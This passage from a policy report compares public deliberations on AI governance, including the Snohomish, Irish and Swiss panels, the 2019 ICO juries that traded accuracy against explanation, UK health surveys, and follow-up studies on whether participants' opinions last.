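| Education | Training for county staff | Courses for all ages; local events | Staff training; public awareness campaigns |
| Liability and redress | Appeals; recourse for leaked data | A levy on providers for lost jobs | Penalties; a complaints process |
| Independent body | A mixed oversight board | A federal office and a separate audit body | A regulator and a separate commissioner |
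| Jobs | A limit on replacing staff narrowly failed | Four of the proposals concern work or career changes | A general principle against replacing people |

Participants in Ireland, Snohomish and Switzerland all recommended education, but they differed on who needs it. In Ireland and Snohomish, much of the training was for people who use AI at work. The Swiss members wanted to teach the whole population, from childhood on, about scams, data protection and dependency on chatbots. The Irish plan would take up some staff time in a health service, while the Swiss plan would involve schools, libraries and adult education across the country.

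The proposed watchdogs differ even more. An Irish regulator could fine a hospital. The Snohomish board would include county employees, who would bring practical knowledge the assembly lacked but make the board less independent of the county it oversees. It is also unclear whether the board could order the county to switch a system off or only advise it to. The county could set up an advisory board quickly and cheaply, but a board with a veto would take power from elected officials and department heads, who would probably resist.

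Part of this variety comes from the tasks the groups were given. A county council can control what its own departments do but has little power over the companies that make AI, so Snohomish members had less reason to propose a tax or a licence. The organisers also steered discussion back to what the county controls, so a few members had to write their environmental proposals on their own time. In Switzerland, the environment came up only as a topic the public should learn about.

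Unlike the randomly selected panels, California's process was open to everyone. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes the results of Engaged California, a state programme that collects residents' views online. The three strongest themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. The randomly selected panels paid much less attention to the first two.

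Volunteers may care more about data centres and corporate power than other people. The question they were given could also explain the difference, because the state asked for ideas on any action it might take. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes a second phase in which a smaller group, chosen to reflect the state's workforce, would discuss the public's suggestions. If that group kept liability near the top, that would suggest the theme has support beyond volunteers.

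### How strong was the agreement?

A list of 35 recommendations doesn't show how much support each one had. Snohomish is the only one of the three bodies with any public vote shares. Barrett and Greene report that one recommendation won every vote and seven others won more than 95%, which means that at most one of the 29 voters objected to each. A recommendation could pass with five people against it.

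The unanimous recommendation was that the county should use AI only if, after weighing factors such as accuracy and accountability, "the tool is the best solution". Enthusiasts and sceptics could both vote for this because it leaves open how often AI is the best solution. Another recommendation, that the county should consider the effects on its budget, received over 95% support but commits the county to very little.

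Some specific proposals that would change what the county does also got more than 95% support, including duties to tell residents that they are dealing with AI, to check harmful results by hand and to audit systems according to their risk. Members disagreed more sharply about rules that would put a definite limit on the use of AI. They argued about the maximum error rate, about banning AI from emails altogether and about replacing staff. The proposal on staff fell one vote short. One member objected that the county couldn't pay for both an AI system and every employee whose work the system does.

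KNKX counts several dozen more proposals that won between 50% and 80% of the vote, which the final report lists as having "broad support". A legislator should not treat these as rejected, because with 29 voters, 23 votes put a proposal in this group and 24 made it a formal recommendation. But 15 votes were also enough for this group, and a proposal that 14 people opposed shows that the voters were split.

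Members could also watch the count on a screen as the votes came in. Individual votes were secret, but undecided members could see which side was winning. Hiding the count until the vote closed would have removed the pressure to join that side, with no drawback.

The Irish threshold was also 80%, but it was weaker because 20 of the 24 jurors only had to find a recommendation tolerable. A recommendation could have passed with 20 jurors who could "live with it" and four who loathed it. This is a reasonable way to find a policy that few people will fight, but it doesn't show that 80% of jurors wanted it. Publishing the number of votes in each of the five categories would show how many jurors liked a recommendation and how many merely accepted it.

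The Swiss report gives no vote counts for individual proposals. Members rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average, and none gave a negative rating. This is strong evidence that they were content with the whole package, but a member who disliked the levy on job losses could still have been pleased with the other 19 proposals.

### Turning a recommendation into law

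A drafter needs to know who has a duty, what they must do, when the duty applies and what happens if they fail. Few recommendations from lay panels include all four, but some come close.

| Recommendation | What a drafter could use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tell residents when they are dealing with AI (Snohomish) | Who must act, how and when | Which systems count |
| Check harmful results by hand and allow an appeal (Snohomish) | Who must act and what triggers the duty | How serious the harm must be; when the check takes place |
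| Create a regulator for AI in health care (Ireland) | A list of powers | How it would fit with existing regulators; a budget |
| Tax providers for lasting job losses (Switzerland) | Who would pay and why | How to prove the cause; the rate; where the money goes |
| Use AI only where it is the best solution (Snohomish) | A general aim | Who decides, and by what measure |

The Snohomish rule on disclosure is almost usable as written. It requires the county to tell residents immediately that they are interacting with an AI communication system, "through plainly stated language or an obvious banner". A drafter might require departments to give the notice before a resident enters any information. That would take little more than a line of text on a website and a recorded sentence on the phone.

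The main difficulty is deciding which systems the rule covers. A chatbot on the county's website clearly counts. Cora probably doesn't, because the caller talks to a human operator, though some callers would want to know that a program was suggesting the questions. An email that an employee drafts with AI and signs falls under a separate recommendation. The EU's AI Act already makes suppliers design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. That law doesn't bind an American county, but it shows that a legislature can write such a duty.

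The unanimous recommendation is at the other extreme. If the county bought an AI system to process building permits and a resident complained that it wasn't "the best solution", nobody could say whether the county had broken the rule. One official might compare the system with the present staff, another with a better-paid staff, and a third with a competing program. A usable rule could instead require a department to publish a comparison with at least one way of doing the work without AI before it buys an AI system. This would take some staff time for each purchase, but a court or an auditor could tell whether the department had done it. This version is narrower than what the members voted for, and some of them might not accept it.

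The rule on harmful results is more important and harder to draft. It requires an employee to verify any algorithmic outcome that has an adverse impact on a resident and to offer a way to appeal. "Adverse impact" could mean losing a benefit or waiting longer for a library book. If the employee may check the decision after it takes effect, a family could go without money for weeks. An employee could also arguably meet the requirement to verify by looking at the result for ten seconds and approving it.

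The staff time needed depends on which of the assembly's recommendations the county follows. The AI system in the earlier welfare office example flags about 60 of every 1,000 claims as fraudulent. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking only the flagged claims takes about 30 hours. But the assembly also recommended that humans always make the final decision, which could mean checking all 1,000 claims, and that would take 500 hours. The county might then have no reason to use the system. Both recommendations passed, so the council would have to decide which to follow.

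Existing law covers some of this. American public agencies must generally give people notice and a hearing before taking away a welfare benefit, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. European data protection law gives people a right to human review of many decisions that a computer makes alone. The Snohomish rule would add most where the county now has no formal appeals. Washington State already requires public agencies to tell people about data breaches, so the recommendation on legal recourse for leaked data would add little unless residents could also claim compensation for the leak itself. The council would then have to decide whether the county or its supplier pays.

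Ireland may not need another regulator. Its medical device regulator already supervises AI that diagnoses disease, under EU rules, and a data protection authority oversees the use of patient records. EU law also limits how far a country can restrict the sale of a device that meets the common standards. Ireland might be able to license hospitals that use AI, but an extra Irish licence for the software itself would probably conflict with EU law. The clearest gaps are that the device rules don't cover other tools, such as programs that plan staff rotas, and that patients have no single place to complain. For a country of about five million people, giving an existing body new duties might be a cheaper way to fill both gaps than creating a regulator and a commissioner.

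The jury's idea would still add something. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes a similar situation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), where many UK laws and regulators deal with some part of AI but nobody coordinates them. People who suffer harm can therefore fail to get redress even though several laws might apply. The jurors noticed a real problem, and the drafter's task is to find the smallest change that solves it.

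The jury's principle that AI should never replace humans would be much harder to enforce. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each scan. If software took over the second reading, it would replace one radiologist but work alongside the other, so a minister could cite the principle for or against the change.

The Swiss levy is the most ambitious of these recommendations and the furthest from being a law. The proposal is to "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI". Suppose a call centre with 100 employees buys a chatbot, and two years later it has 70. Ten people retired and the company didn't replace them, five left for better jobs, and the company lost a large client. AI may have caused 15 of the 30 job losses, or only five. The chatbot's supplier would pay the levy, although it didn't dismiss anyone and may be based abroad, while the call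 centre that saved the wages would pay nothing.

A new federal tax in Switzerland would probably also need a constitutional amendment, which requires a majority of voters and of cantons in a referendum. Unemployment insurance, funded by employers and employees, already supports people who lose their jobs for any reason. If the aim is to help those people, the insurance could pay for more retraining without anyone having to prove that AI was responsible. A general tax on profits would be simpler if the aim is to make AI companies share their gains. Members could have chosen between these aims if someone had explained the difference, but four days for five large issues left little time for that.

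Panels with more time and legal help write more precise recommendations. Washington State's official AI task force worked for two years, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. The Snohomish members had 40 hours and spent much of that time learning what AI is. The task force recommended, among other things, that police officers should have to attest to the accuracy of reports they write with AI. This specifies who must do what, and when, in terms a legislature could adopt almost unchanged.

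It would be unfair to expect a panel like that to do legal drafting, and county lawyers can do it afterwards. But a lawyer who turns "adverse impact" into a list of ten types of decision has to settle questions that the members left open, and may do so in the way that is easiest for the county. Organisers could avoid this by having a drafter ask members on the last weekend which decisions they had in mind, or by inviting members back for an evening to read the draft ordinance before the council votes.

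## How do participants weigh the benefits of AI against its risks?

A panel that writes its own recommendations can ask for everything it wants. The Snohomish assembly, for example, called for human checks without having to say what the county should give up in exchange. In a forced choice, participants can get more of one thing they want only by accepting less of another, so their answers show how much they value each.

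In the clearest forced choice on AI so far, two British juries had to decide in February 2019 how much accuracy they would give up to get an explanation of an AI system's decisions.

### Accuracy or an explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, was preparing guidance on how organisations should explain AI decisions to the people affected. It commissioned the juries with a patient safety research centre at the University of Manchester. The Jefferson Center and a British partner ran the first jury in Coventry and repeated it in Manchester the following week. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days, and both had the same facilitators, materials and witnesses.

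The Jefferson Center describes the recruitment as random, but *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) reports that jurors applied through adverts, mostly on a job website, and received £500. The organisers chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match jurors' views on automated decisions to those in a national survey.

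During the first two days, one specialist explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanations, another covered the law, a third argued for accuracy, and a fourth argued for explanations. Jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution.

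In each scenario, participants chose among the same three systems. With system A, anyone could trace the reasoning from start to finish. With system B, people could find out which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C offered almost no explanation. ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) gives their accuracy as 75%, 85% and 95%, or 250, 150 and 50 wrong decisions per 1,000.

| System | Explanation | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Votes: stroke | Votes: kidneys | Votes: recruitment | Votes: criminal justice |
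|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full | 250 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B | Partial | 150 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C | Almost none | 50 | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

System C won 86% of the votes for stroke and 92% for kidneys, but only 25% for recruitment and 22% for criminal justice.

Replacing system C with system B gives 1,000 people a partial explanation but causes 100 more wrong decisions. Replacing system C with system A causes 200 more. Nearly all the jurors rejected both trade-offs in the health scenarios. In the criminal justice scenario, 28 of the 36 accepted at least 100 extra errors per 1,000 people, and 15 of those accepted 200.

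These totals count missed strokes and false alarms equally, though a missed stroke is usually worse. A system with 50 errors per 1,000 could make mostly one kind or mostly the other.

The two juries voted similarly on three of the scenarios. On recruitment, Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B. The combined 20 votes for system B therefore give a misleading impression of agreement. The ICO would have had a clearly preferred recruitment system if it had paid for only the Coventry jury, and none if it had paid for only the Manchester jury, though chance alone can produce sizeable differences between groups of 18.

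### When jurors wanted an explanation

In the health scenarios, jurors thought mainly about the harm a mistake could do. They expected a more accurate system to save lives after a stroke and waste fewer kidneys, and many felt that the explanation could come later. They also noted that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnosed a stroke. A group in Coventry compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out.

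On recruitment, jurors doubted that there is always one best person for a job, which makes it hard to say what 95% accuracy would mean. An explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time and might reveal bias in the system.

The jurors debated criminal justice most passionately. They doubted that software could handle such a complicated judgment without human involvement, and they wanted offenders to know what they had to change. Some who preferred system C thought it would put the public at less risk or remove the prejudices of individual officers.

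When asked general questions about explanations on the last day, most jurors thought that explaining an AI decision matters less where people wouldn't expect a human to explain it, and that elsewhere the explanation should resemble a human's. Only one juror wanted AI systems to explain decisions that a human normally wouldn't, and nobody wanted explanations in every context. The majority's principle is probably more useful to a regulator than the votes because it also applies to uses of AI that the juries never discussed. Its drawback is that if police officers explain too little today, an AI system that matches current practice will too.

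The choice of witnesses may have affected the contrast between health care and the other scenarios. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes, but the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems. Hearing from a patient who needed a good match may have raised the vote for accuracy. The choice of witnesses doesn't easily account for the demand for explanations in the other scenarios, because hearing from a rejected job applicant would probably have increased that demand.

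### Faster access or more safeguards

More recent studies have asked the public to weigh the benefits of getting AI sooner against the risks of using it too soon. In March and April 2026 the polling company Ipsos held three workshops for the Health Foundation, a British charity, with people from York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The results were meant to inform the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which was advising the UK's medical regulator. According to the commission's *Research Engagement Report*, one of the four core questions was how participants would trade off outcomes such as accuracy, speed and equity. The commission reports 75 participants, while Ipsos reports 78.

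Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports that participants valued speed as a way to cut waiting times, but only once accuracy and human oversight were assured. They generally expected an AI tool to perform at least as well as the relevant clinician in a real-world setting, but accepted lighter requirements for low-risk uses such as administration. The full report, *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026), describes this support as conditional on strong safeguards.

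The 2019 votes on health care are consistent with the standard that an AI system should match a clinician. Van der Veer and colleagues describe system A as less accurate than a human expert, system B as about as accurate and system C as more accurate. System A received one of the 72 votes in the two health scenarios.

Putting safety strictly before speed is harder to apply when delay can also harm patients. Suppose a tool for reading scans would save 40 lives a year, but another year of trials would postpone its launch. The tool may also have a hidden fault that would kill 200 people before anyone noticed, and the trials would find it. On average, the trials would save more lives than would be lost to the delay only if the chance of such a fault is above 20%. Someone who cares only about safety could therefore support an early launch if they thought the chance was lower. A regulator can't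 decide whether to require the extra year just by knowing that people generally prefer safety to speed.

The commission also paid for three two-hour online workshops with people whose views health services often miss: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They discussed four trade-offs, including safety against innovation and speed against scrutiny. All three groups supported innovation in principle but prioritised safety, and people with a learning disability ruled out some high-stakes uses. Carers disagreed about how much speed they would give up for reassurance. Participants were recruited through charities and the workshops were very short, so they are better evidence of particular concerns than of how common those concerns are.

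Large surveys have given people more clear-cut choices, but without briefing or discussion. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) surveyed 8,000 people in the UK in 2025 and asked them to choose between priorities in five pairs.

| Priority A | Chose A | Chose B | Priority B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | 28% | AI tools are available quickly |
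| Strict rules on AI | 71% | 29% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK |
| A human checks the tool's outputs | 70% | 30% | Test results arrive as quickly as possible |
| AI tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | 50% | People can explain the tools' results |
| Health advice arrives as quickly as possible | 45% | 55% | Health advice always comes from a person |

The jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanation, but the surveyed public split evenly. Deliberation might explain the difference, but so might the wording of the questions or the six years between them. Jurors knew that choosing the better explanation would mean at least 100 more errors per 1,000 decisions about strokes or kidneys. Survey respondents chose between two general aims, without being told how many more errors to expect.

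Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary rules for AI and chose one rule from each pair. A rule could aim mainly at safety or at innovation, put governments or companies in charge, and apply nationally or internationally. People chose rules aimed at safety about 56% of the time and rules aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Respondents in every country preferred safety, though in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

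Because these rules differed in several ways at once, the answers also suggest what people would give up for safety. Respondents preferred government control and international rules by only about three points each. If the effects add up, the average respondent would prefer a safety-first rule that lacked both features to an innovation-first rule that had them. But the rules didn't specify amounts of safety or innovation, so a legislator can't tell from the answers how many months of delay the public would accept.

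### When a safeguard has no price

Before they voted on the kidney system, the 2019 jurors rated how important it was for a patient to receive an explanation. Thirteen called it very or fairly important, but only three chose a system that offered even a partial one. At least ten jurors therefore valued explanations but gave them up for greater accuracy. In the criminal justice scenario, 26 called an explanation important and 28 chose a system that provided one. If the ICO had asked only how important explanations were, it would have overestimated jurors' willingness to sacrifice accuracy for them in kidney matching, but not in criminal justice.

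Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 doctors in which 88% preferred explainable AI. Nobody asked those doctors what they would give up for it. The juries don't contradict the survey, because most people would choose an explanation if they had to give up nothing for it.

Approval of AI "with safeguards", such as the support for AI agents in the 2025 forum, often doesn't show what people would give up for those safeguards. The Health Foundation told half of its respondents that staff would check an AI system's decisions and the other half that nobody was meant to. With checks, 50% were happy for AI to choose their treatment and 35% were not. Support was much lower without checks. This is good evidence that people want them, but respondents didn't have to accept a longer wait or a higher cost to get them.

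Sometimes a safeguard that people want would remove much of AI's benefit. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, notes that many of the public's concerns have no technical fix, and that the desire for human involvement conflicts with the savings that companies promise. A court may save no time if a judge has to reconsider every AI decision from the beginning. People who support AI in courts only on the condition that judges do this are in practice close to people who oppose it.

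To show participants the trade-off, organisers have to tell them what resources each safeguard requires. For example, if a hospital takes 1,000 scans a week and a radiologist needs five minutes to check each AI reading, checking them all would take about 83 hours. If the hospital has only 50 hours available, it can check 600 scans, and the queue will grow by 400 every week. The hospital could accept the longer queue, take money from another service to pay for more radiologists, or rely on the AI reading alone for the 400 scans with the lowest risk. Endorsing "AI with human oversight" doesn't show which of these options a panel prefers.

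One way to ask for that decision is to give each participant the 50 hours as a budget to divide between checking scans and other work, such as seeing patients. This shows how much of a safeguard people want when it takes resources from something else they value. Rankings are quicker and, like the Swiss survey's limit of two priorities, stop participants from putting everything first. But a ranking doesn't show how much more important someone's first choice is than their second.

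Organisers can learn how participants weigh benefits against risks by offering paired options and varying the amounts. They might first ask participants to choose between checking every scan, with results in three weeks, and checking only the uncertain ones, with results in three days. They would then shorten the three-week wait to two weeks, and later to one. The wait at which someone switches to full checking shows how long a delay that person would accept for it. In a large deliberative poll, organisers could randomly assign different waits to different groups so that nobody has to answer a long series of similar questions.

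Giving participants estimates of each option's drawbacks also gives organisers a new way to influence the result. A ministry that wanted fewer human checks could exaggerate how long they take. The estimates should therefore come from several sources, and members should be able to question the people who produced them. When an estimate is uncertain, it would be better to ask the question with both a low and a high figure than to pick one.

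### Was the choice artificial?

*Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, by the innovation foundation Nesta, describes a November 2025 Nesta poll in which 2,050 British adults had to choose between two views of AI. 41% leaned towards the view that AI is dangerous or unproven and that the public sector should not use it, while 29% leaned towards the view that AI can be transformative and should be widely adopted. Someone who thinks AI is unproven but would like to see careful trials agrees with half of the first view and perhaps half of the second, so the figures are a poor guide to what such people want.

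Some people reject the choice between regulation and innovation. ai@cam (2026), a University of Cambridge initiative on AI, argues that much useful innovation depends on institutions that can regulate and evaluate AI in a trustworthy way. This is plausible for a health service as a whole, since doctors won't use tools they distrust. But testing a particular tool for six more months still delays patients' access to it by that long.

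The 2019 juries face a similar objection. Van der Veer and colleagues chose the three accuracy levels to offer clear choices and didn't claim that the levels matched real systems. They also assumed that a better explanation makes a system less accurate, though they acknowledged that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones. McGrath (2021) argues in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* that other measures and forms of explanation could have led to different findings.

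Evidence from industry supports part of the objection. After the juries, the ICO held meetings with people who develop, buy or use AI systems. Some senior executives said that organisations used technical difficulty as an excuse for not explaining decisions, when the real obstacle was more likely to be cost. If so, the choice is often between explaining a decision and saving money. Some jurors had already given lower costs as a reason to do without explanations. Asking jurors to weigh each explanation against its cost in pounds might have been more realistic than asking them to weigh it against additional errors.

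The jurors' question may also have led them to overlook one of the main uses of an explanation, which is to find mistakes. The ICO acknowledges that the wording may have encouraged jurors to think about the majority who get a correct decision. Someone wrongly refused a place on the rehabilitation programme could use an explanation to appeal. System A makes 250 errors per 1,000, so appeals would have to correct 200 of them, or 80%, to match system C's 50. System B would need 100 of its 150 errors corrected, or about 67%. That many corrections would be hard to achieve, and a stroke patient has no time to appeal. For job applicants and offenders, however, appeals could make the final difference in errors much smaller than the one the jurors saw.

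The invented figures weaken the health results more than the others. Jurors who accepted 100 or 200 extra errors to get an explanation for offenders would presumably accept five, so the case for explanations in criminal justice becomes stronger if the real number is lower than the juries assumed. But jurors who refused to accept 100 extra errors in stroke diagnosis might still accept five, or one. Their votes show only that they would not accept a large number of extra errors in exchange for an explanation.

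Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a law entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision may go against citizens' preferences, particularly where a good explanation would make the system less accurate. The votes support this if the loss of accuracy is large. A legislator could write that condition into the rule, for example by allowing a hospital to use an unexplained system only if the best explainable one makes at least 20 more errors per 1,000 decisions. A new jury would be suited to choosing the number, provided the organisers test several gaps in accuracy instead of one.

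## How long do the conclusions hold?

A panel's conclusion can go out of date because its members drift back towards what they thought before they met, or because the facts behind their opinions change. Suppose a jury decides that a hospital may use an unexplained AI system only if the best explainable one makes at least 20 more errors per 1,000 decisions. Before writing that number into law, a regulator would want to know whether the jurors would still choose 20 a year later, and whether the systems they compared will still be on sale.

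### America in One Room, ten months later

The most thorough follow-up concerns America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, which had 523 participants and a control group of 844. Republicans and Democrats arrived extremely polarised on 26 of the 47 proposals and moved significantly closer on 20 of them over the weekend.

Some of the shifts were large. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) reports that Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%, and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%.

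Fishkin and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, in the middle of a bitter presidential campaign. To summarise people's views, they averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average scores were:

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
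| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

After ten months, a little over a quarter of the shift on immigration was left, and about a sixth of the shift on foreign policy. Health care was the exception. Nearly all of that shift lasted, but it was small to begin with.

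Across all 26 proposals, about a third of the change remained. Even that third can't be attributed to the weekend, because Fishkin and colleagues found that the long-term effect appeared to "wash out" when they compared participants with the control group. Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party also faded.

Political engagement lasted longer. In 2020, participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign closely and to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They had not improved on that question by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned the answer later, presumably because they were paying more attention to politics.

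The two groups also planned to vote differently. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% of the control group. It would be very surprising if one weekend a year earlier had caused a gap that large, especially since most of the changes in policy views had disappeared.

Changes in policy views explain only a little of the gap in Biden support between participants and the control group. The researchers estimate that the shift in views over the weekend made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, or about 6 points among those with middling views. They also built a statistical model from the control group's answers, and it predicted most participants' votes quite accurately from what they had said before the event. Some of the gap may therefore have existed before the event. The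 study's evidence that participants became more engaged is stronger than its evidence that deliberation turned one in seven of them into Biden voters.

### Polls where more of the change lasted

A later poll by some of the same organisers had more lasting effects. In June 2023 a national sample of voters met online to discuss how the United States runs its elections. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* gives the results of a survey of more than 500 participants and a control group, taken about three months later.

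| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Share of the change that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | About half |
| Don't let party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls or during the count | 49% | 72% | 59% | Over two fifths |
| Use ranked-choice voting in primaries for Congress | 44% | 53% | 49% | Over half |
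| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | All |
| Make each state's chief election official non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | All |
| Keep the current system of single-member districts | 46% | 40% | 39% | All |

For every position in the table, the change over the whole period differed significantly from the control group's. The two largest shifts had shrunk by about half, while several smaller ones held completely.

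This result is compatible with the one from 2019, because three months is a much shorter test than ten months and the second survey came well before the 2024 election. The lab's summary also describes only the changes that lasted, so it doesn't show how many others disappeared. A lawmaker could reasonably expect a good part of a panel's change of opinion to last a few months, but has less reason to expect it to last a year.

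Participants may remember what they learned even if their opinions change again. In 2000, participants in a Danish deliberative poll discussed whether the country should adopt the euro. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, at least 20% changed their minds more than once, but the gains in knowledge remained three months later. Participants had learned the arguments they disagreed with as well as those they agreed with.

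A deliberative poll can also have lasting effects on how people vote. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes a 2021 poll on climate and energy with 962 participants and 661 controls. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. A year later, participants who gave climate change more weight in their vote were much more likely to want the Democrats to control Congress, but there was almost no such link in the control group.

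The researchers ran the same comparison for crime and the state of democracy, which participants had not discussed, and found no difference between the groups, so the discussions probably caused the result on climate. That result still doesn't show that people kept their opinions on particular policies, such as building a new generation of nuclear power plants.

### Has anyone gone back to the participants of an AI poll?

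Apparently, none of the six deliberative polls on AI with published results or summaries surveyed participants again later to see whether their opinions had lasted. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes the Norwegian poll of 2022 as a comparison of answers before and after the event, and the accounts of the other five mention no later survey either. The Norwegian poll's large increases in support for AI in public services could have lasted for years or vanished within months.

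The closest available evidence comes from a 2024 poll of more than 400 first-time voters in the United States, who discussed social media regulation among other subjects. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports on two follow-up surveys, one before that year's election and one after. Some changes of opinion persisted. Participants were still aware of the trade-offs in using AI to moderate social media and still preferred education to regulation. However, the abstract gives no percentages, and AI was only part of one topic.

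It is hard to guess how stable opinions on AI would be. Political campaigns put less pressure on people to agree with their party about chatbots than about immigration, which should help opinions last. But most people now have new experiences with AI all the time, which may change their minds. In Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots, even the control group's opinions moved within weeks.

Organisers could find out fairly cheaply whether opinions last by surveying participants again. A questionnaire costs far less than a weekend of discussion, and 491 of the 523 people who went to Dallas answered the survey ten months later. Meta's 2023 participants may also be easy to survey again, because they were recruited from YouGov's panels, whose members answer surveys regularly. A useful follow-up would include a control group and test knowledge as well as opinions, as Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2022)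 did a year after a deliberative poll in Hungary.

### When does a lawmaker need opinions that last?

Fishkin and colleagues argue that it wouldn't matter much for a public consultation if participants went back to their old views, because its purpose is to learn what people think "when the issues are fresh" and they have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade, and people return to their usual friends and news sources, which may give them only one side. They accept that this is a problem for anyone who hopes deliberation will change society more widely.

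If participants return to their earlier views because they forget what they learned, their conclusions are no less sound, just as a jury's verdict is no worse because the jurors later forget the evidence. But a judge would want to know if new evidence had changed the jurors' minds, or if some of them had agreed only to end the deliberations, and the same reasons would matter if participants changed back.

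Suppose 70% of a panel want a person to give approval before an AI system can stop anyone's benefits, and a year later only 55% do. If those who changed their minds have forgotten how often the system flags honest claimants, the first figure is the better guide. If they have since read that staff approve nearly everything the system suggests, the second figure is better because they have learned something relevant. If they originally went along with their group to avoid an argument, the 70% was never a considered judgment. A survey that repeats only the original question can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers should also ask people why they changed their minds.

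How long opinions need to last also depends on what a law will require of the public. A rule that websites must tell visitors when they are talking to a chatbot puts almost no burden on the public, and it will work even if the panel loses interest in it. But requiring a radiologist to check every AI reading could lengthen waiting lists for years, and politicians would have to defend that rule at several elections to voters who never heard the arguments for it.

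If people who spent a weekend on the subject have returned to their old opinions ten months later and no longer support the radiology rule, a press release about their conclusions is unlikely to persuade everyone else. The legislator may still decide that the rule is right, but will need to keep making the case for it. Fishkin's reply is therefore much less useful for judging whether a policy will keep enough support to survive than for judging whether it is justified.

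### Which conclusions survive new technology?

Participants' advice can become outdated even if their opinions don't change. How quickly this happens depends on how much their conclusions rely on facts about current AI. A conclusion can be a principle (what people value), a condition (what must be true before a use of AI is acceptable), or a threshold (a condition with a number attached).

| Kind of conclusion | Example | What would make it out of date |
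|---|---|---|
| Principle | People should know when they are dealing with a machine | A change in what people value |
| Condition | An AI agent may handle medical or financial tasks if the user approves each action first | Evidence that users approve actions without reading them |
| Threshold | A county must stop using an AI system that is wrong more than 15% of the time | Better systems, or a change in how often staff make mistakes |

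Principles last longest, but they give a drafter the least to work with. Thresholds are ready to use and go out of date soonest.

Conditions are easy to mistake for principles because the facts they rely on are often unstated. Requiring the user's approval, for example, is a safeguard only as long as people read the requests. Most people probably will if an agent asks three times a week, but they will start clicking "yes" without looking if it asks 200 times a day. The condition would still be in the law, but it would no longer give people the control that the panel had in mind.

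Something similar has already happened to a conclusion from Meta's 2023 poll on chatbots. In all four countries, support rose for letting chatbots use past conversations, provided that users know about this and can see and delete those conversations. That condition makes sense for a program that only produces text. If a user mentions a bad back, the chatbot might later suggest a special chair. If the user then deletes the conversation, the suggestions should stop, and mentioning the bad back has no other consequences.

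The 2025 forum discussed AI agents, which the Freeman Spogli Institute describes as software that can "reason, plan, and act on behalf of users". An agent that remembers a user's bad back could order a chair, or mention the condition when it fills in an insurance form. Deleting the conversation wouldn't cancel the order or remove the condition from the insurer's records. The safeguard that participants approved in 2023 therefore gives much less protection against an agent than against a chatbot.

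The principle behind it has held up better. Participants in 2023 wanted users to know what was happening and to have some control over it, and the different group that met in 2025 wanted agents to get approval before completing risky actions. Approval gives users control over an agent's actions, roughly as deletion gave them control over stored conversations. A regulator who had recorded the reason for the deletion rule, and not only that "users must be able to delete their history", could have seen that agents needed another safeguard.

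Thresholds last longer if the drafter ties them to a measure that changes with circumstances. The county could set its limit at its own staff's error rate on the same task instead of at 15%. A system with an 8% error rate would then pass if staff were wrong 10% of the time. If better training cut the staff's error rate to 4%, the system would fail without anyone amending the rule. This would work only while enough people still did the job by hand to provide a comparison. Once software had handled every case for a few years, the county would need another standard.

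### What happened to Colorado's AI act
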